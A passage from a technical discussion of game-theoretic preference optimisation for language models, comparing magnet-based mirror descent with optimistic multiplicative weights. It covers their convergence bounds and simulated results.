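In the long run, this allows as much drift as replacing the magnet every 1/w + 1/(αη) updates and solving each game exactly. With the settings Sokota and colleagues used in small poker games (w = 0.05, α = 1 and η = 0.1), that is every 30 updates. At w = 1, the update reduces to plain mirror descent with step size v.

Drift also gradually weakens the influence of the original reference model, whose main advantage as a magnet is that it already writes sensible text.

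### Optimistic updates without a magnet

The main alternative is to drop the magnet and use optimistic multiplicative weights, which approaches the equilibrium of the original game directly. Chen and colleagues prove that this method converges exponentially for any step size below 1, but only after an initial delay. Their proof allows the game to have many equilibria but requires at least one that gives every response a positive probability. As with COMAL's theorem, a language model is unlikely to meet this condition.

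The guaranteed delay can be enormous. Unless the step size is extremely small, the bound is of order

D³ (ηL)² A² / [ (1 − 4η²L²) C⁴ ε⁶ ]

Here D is the starting policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium, A is the number of responses, L is the largest payoff and ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. C measures the size of payoff differences at a given distance from equilibrium. With a thousand responses, ε is at most 0.001, so A²/ε⁶ alone is at least 10²⁴. Chen and colleagues believe the bound is far from tight. It still improves on earlier work, in which the delay grew exponentially with 1/ε. The exponentially slow examples that Lazarsfeld and colleagues found do not directly contradict the bound, because the new theorem covers only symmetric games and the bound also depends on C, which can be very small.

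Optimistic methods also converge in some games with more than two players. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large family of these methods converges exponentially fast in harmonic games, where the players' incentives to switch actions tend to form cycles, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors.

In simulated preference games with 10 responses, the optimistic method converged exponentially, as the theorem predicts. It also did better than the other methods in games with 100 responses, where a neural network represented the policy. MPO failed to converge despite an extensive search for good settings, and Chen and colleagues suggest that ten gradient steps per update were too few. The temperature of 0.001 was also very unfavorable to magnetic methods. At the largest step size that is safe in every preference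 game, the bound in the theorem for a fixed magnet would take about 170,000 updates to halve. If Chen and colleagues' code followed MPO's pseudocode, the frozen opponent would be another reason for the failure. They lacked the computing power to test the optimistic method on a large language model. Removing the magnet there would also remove the protection against errors in the preference model.
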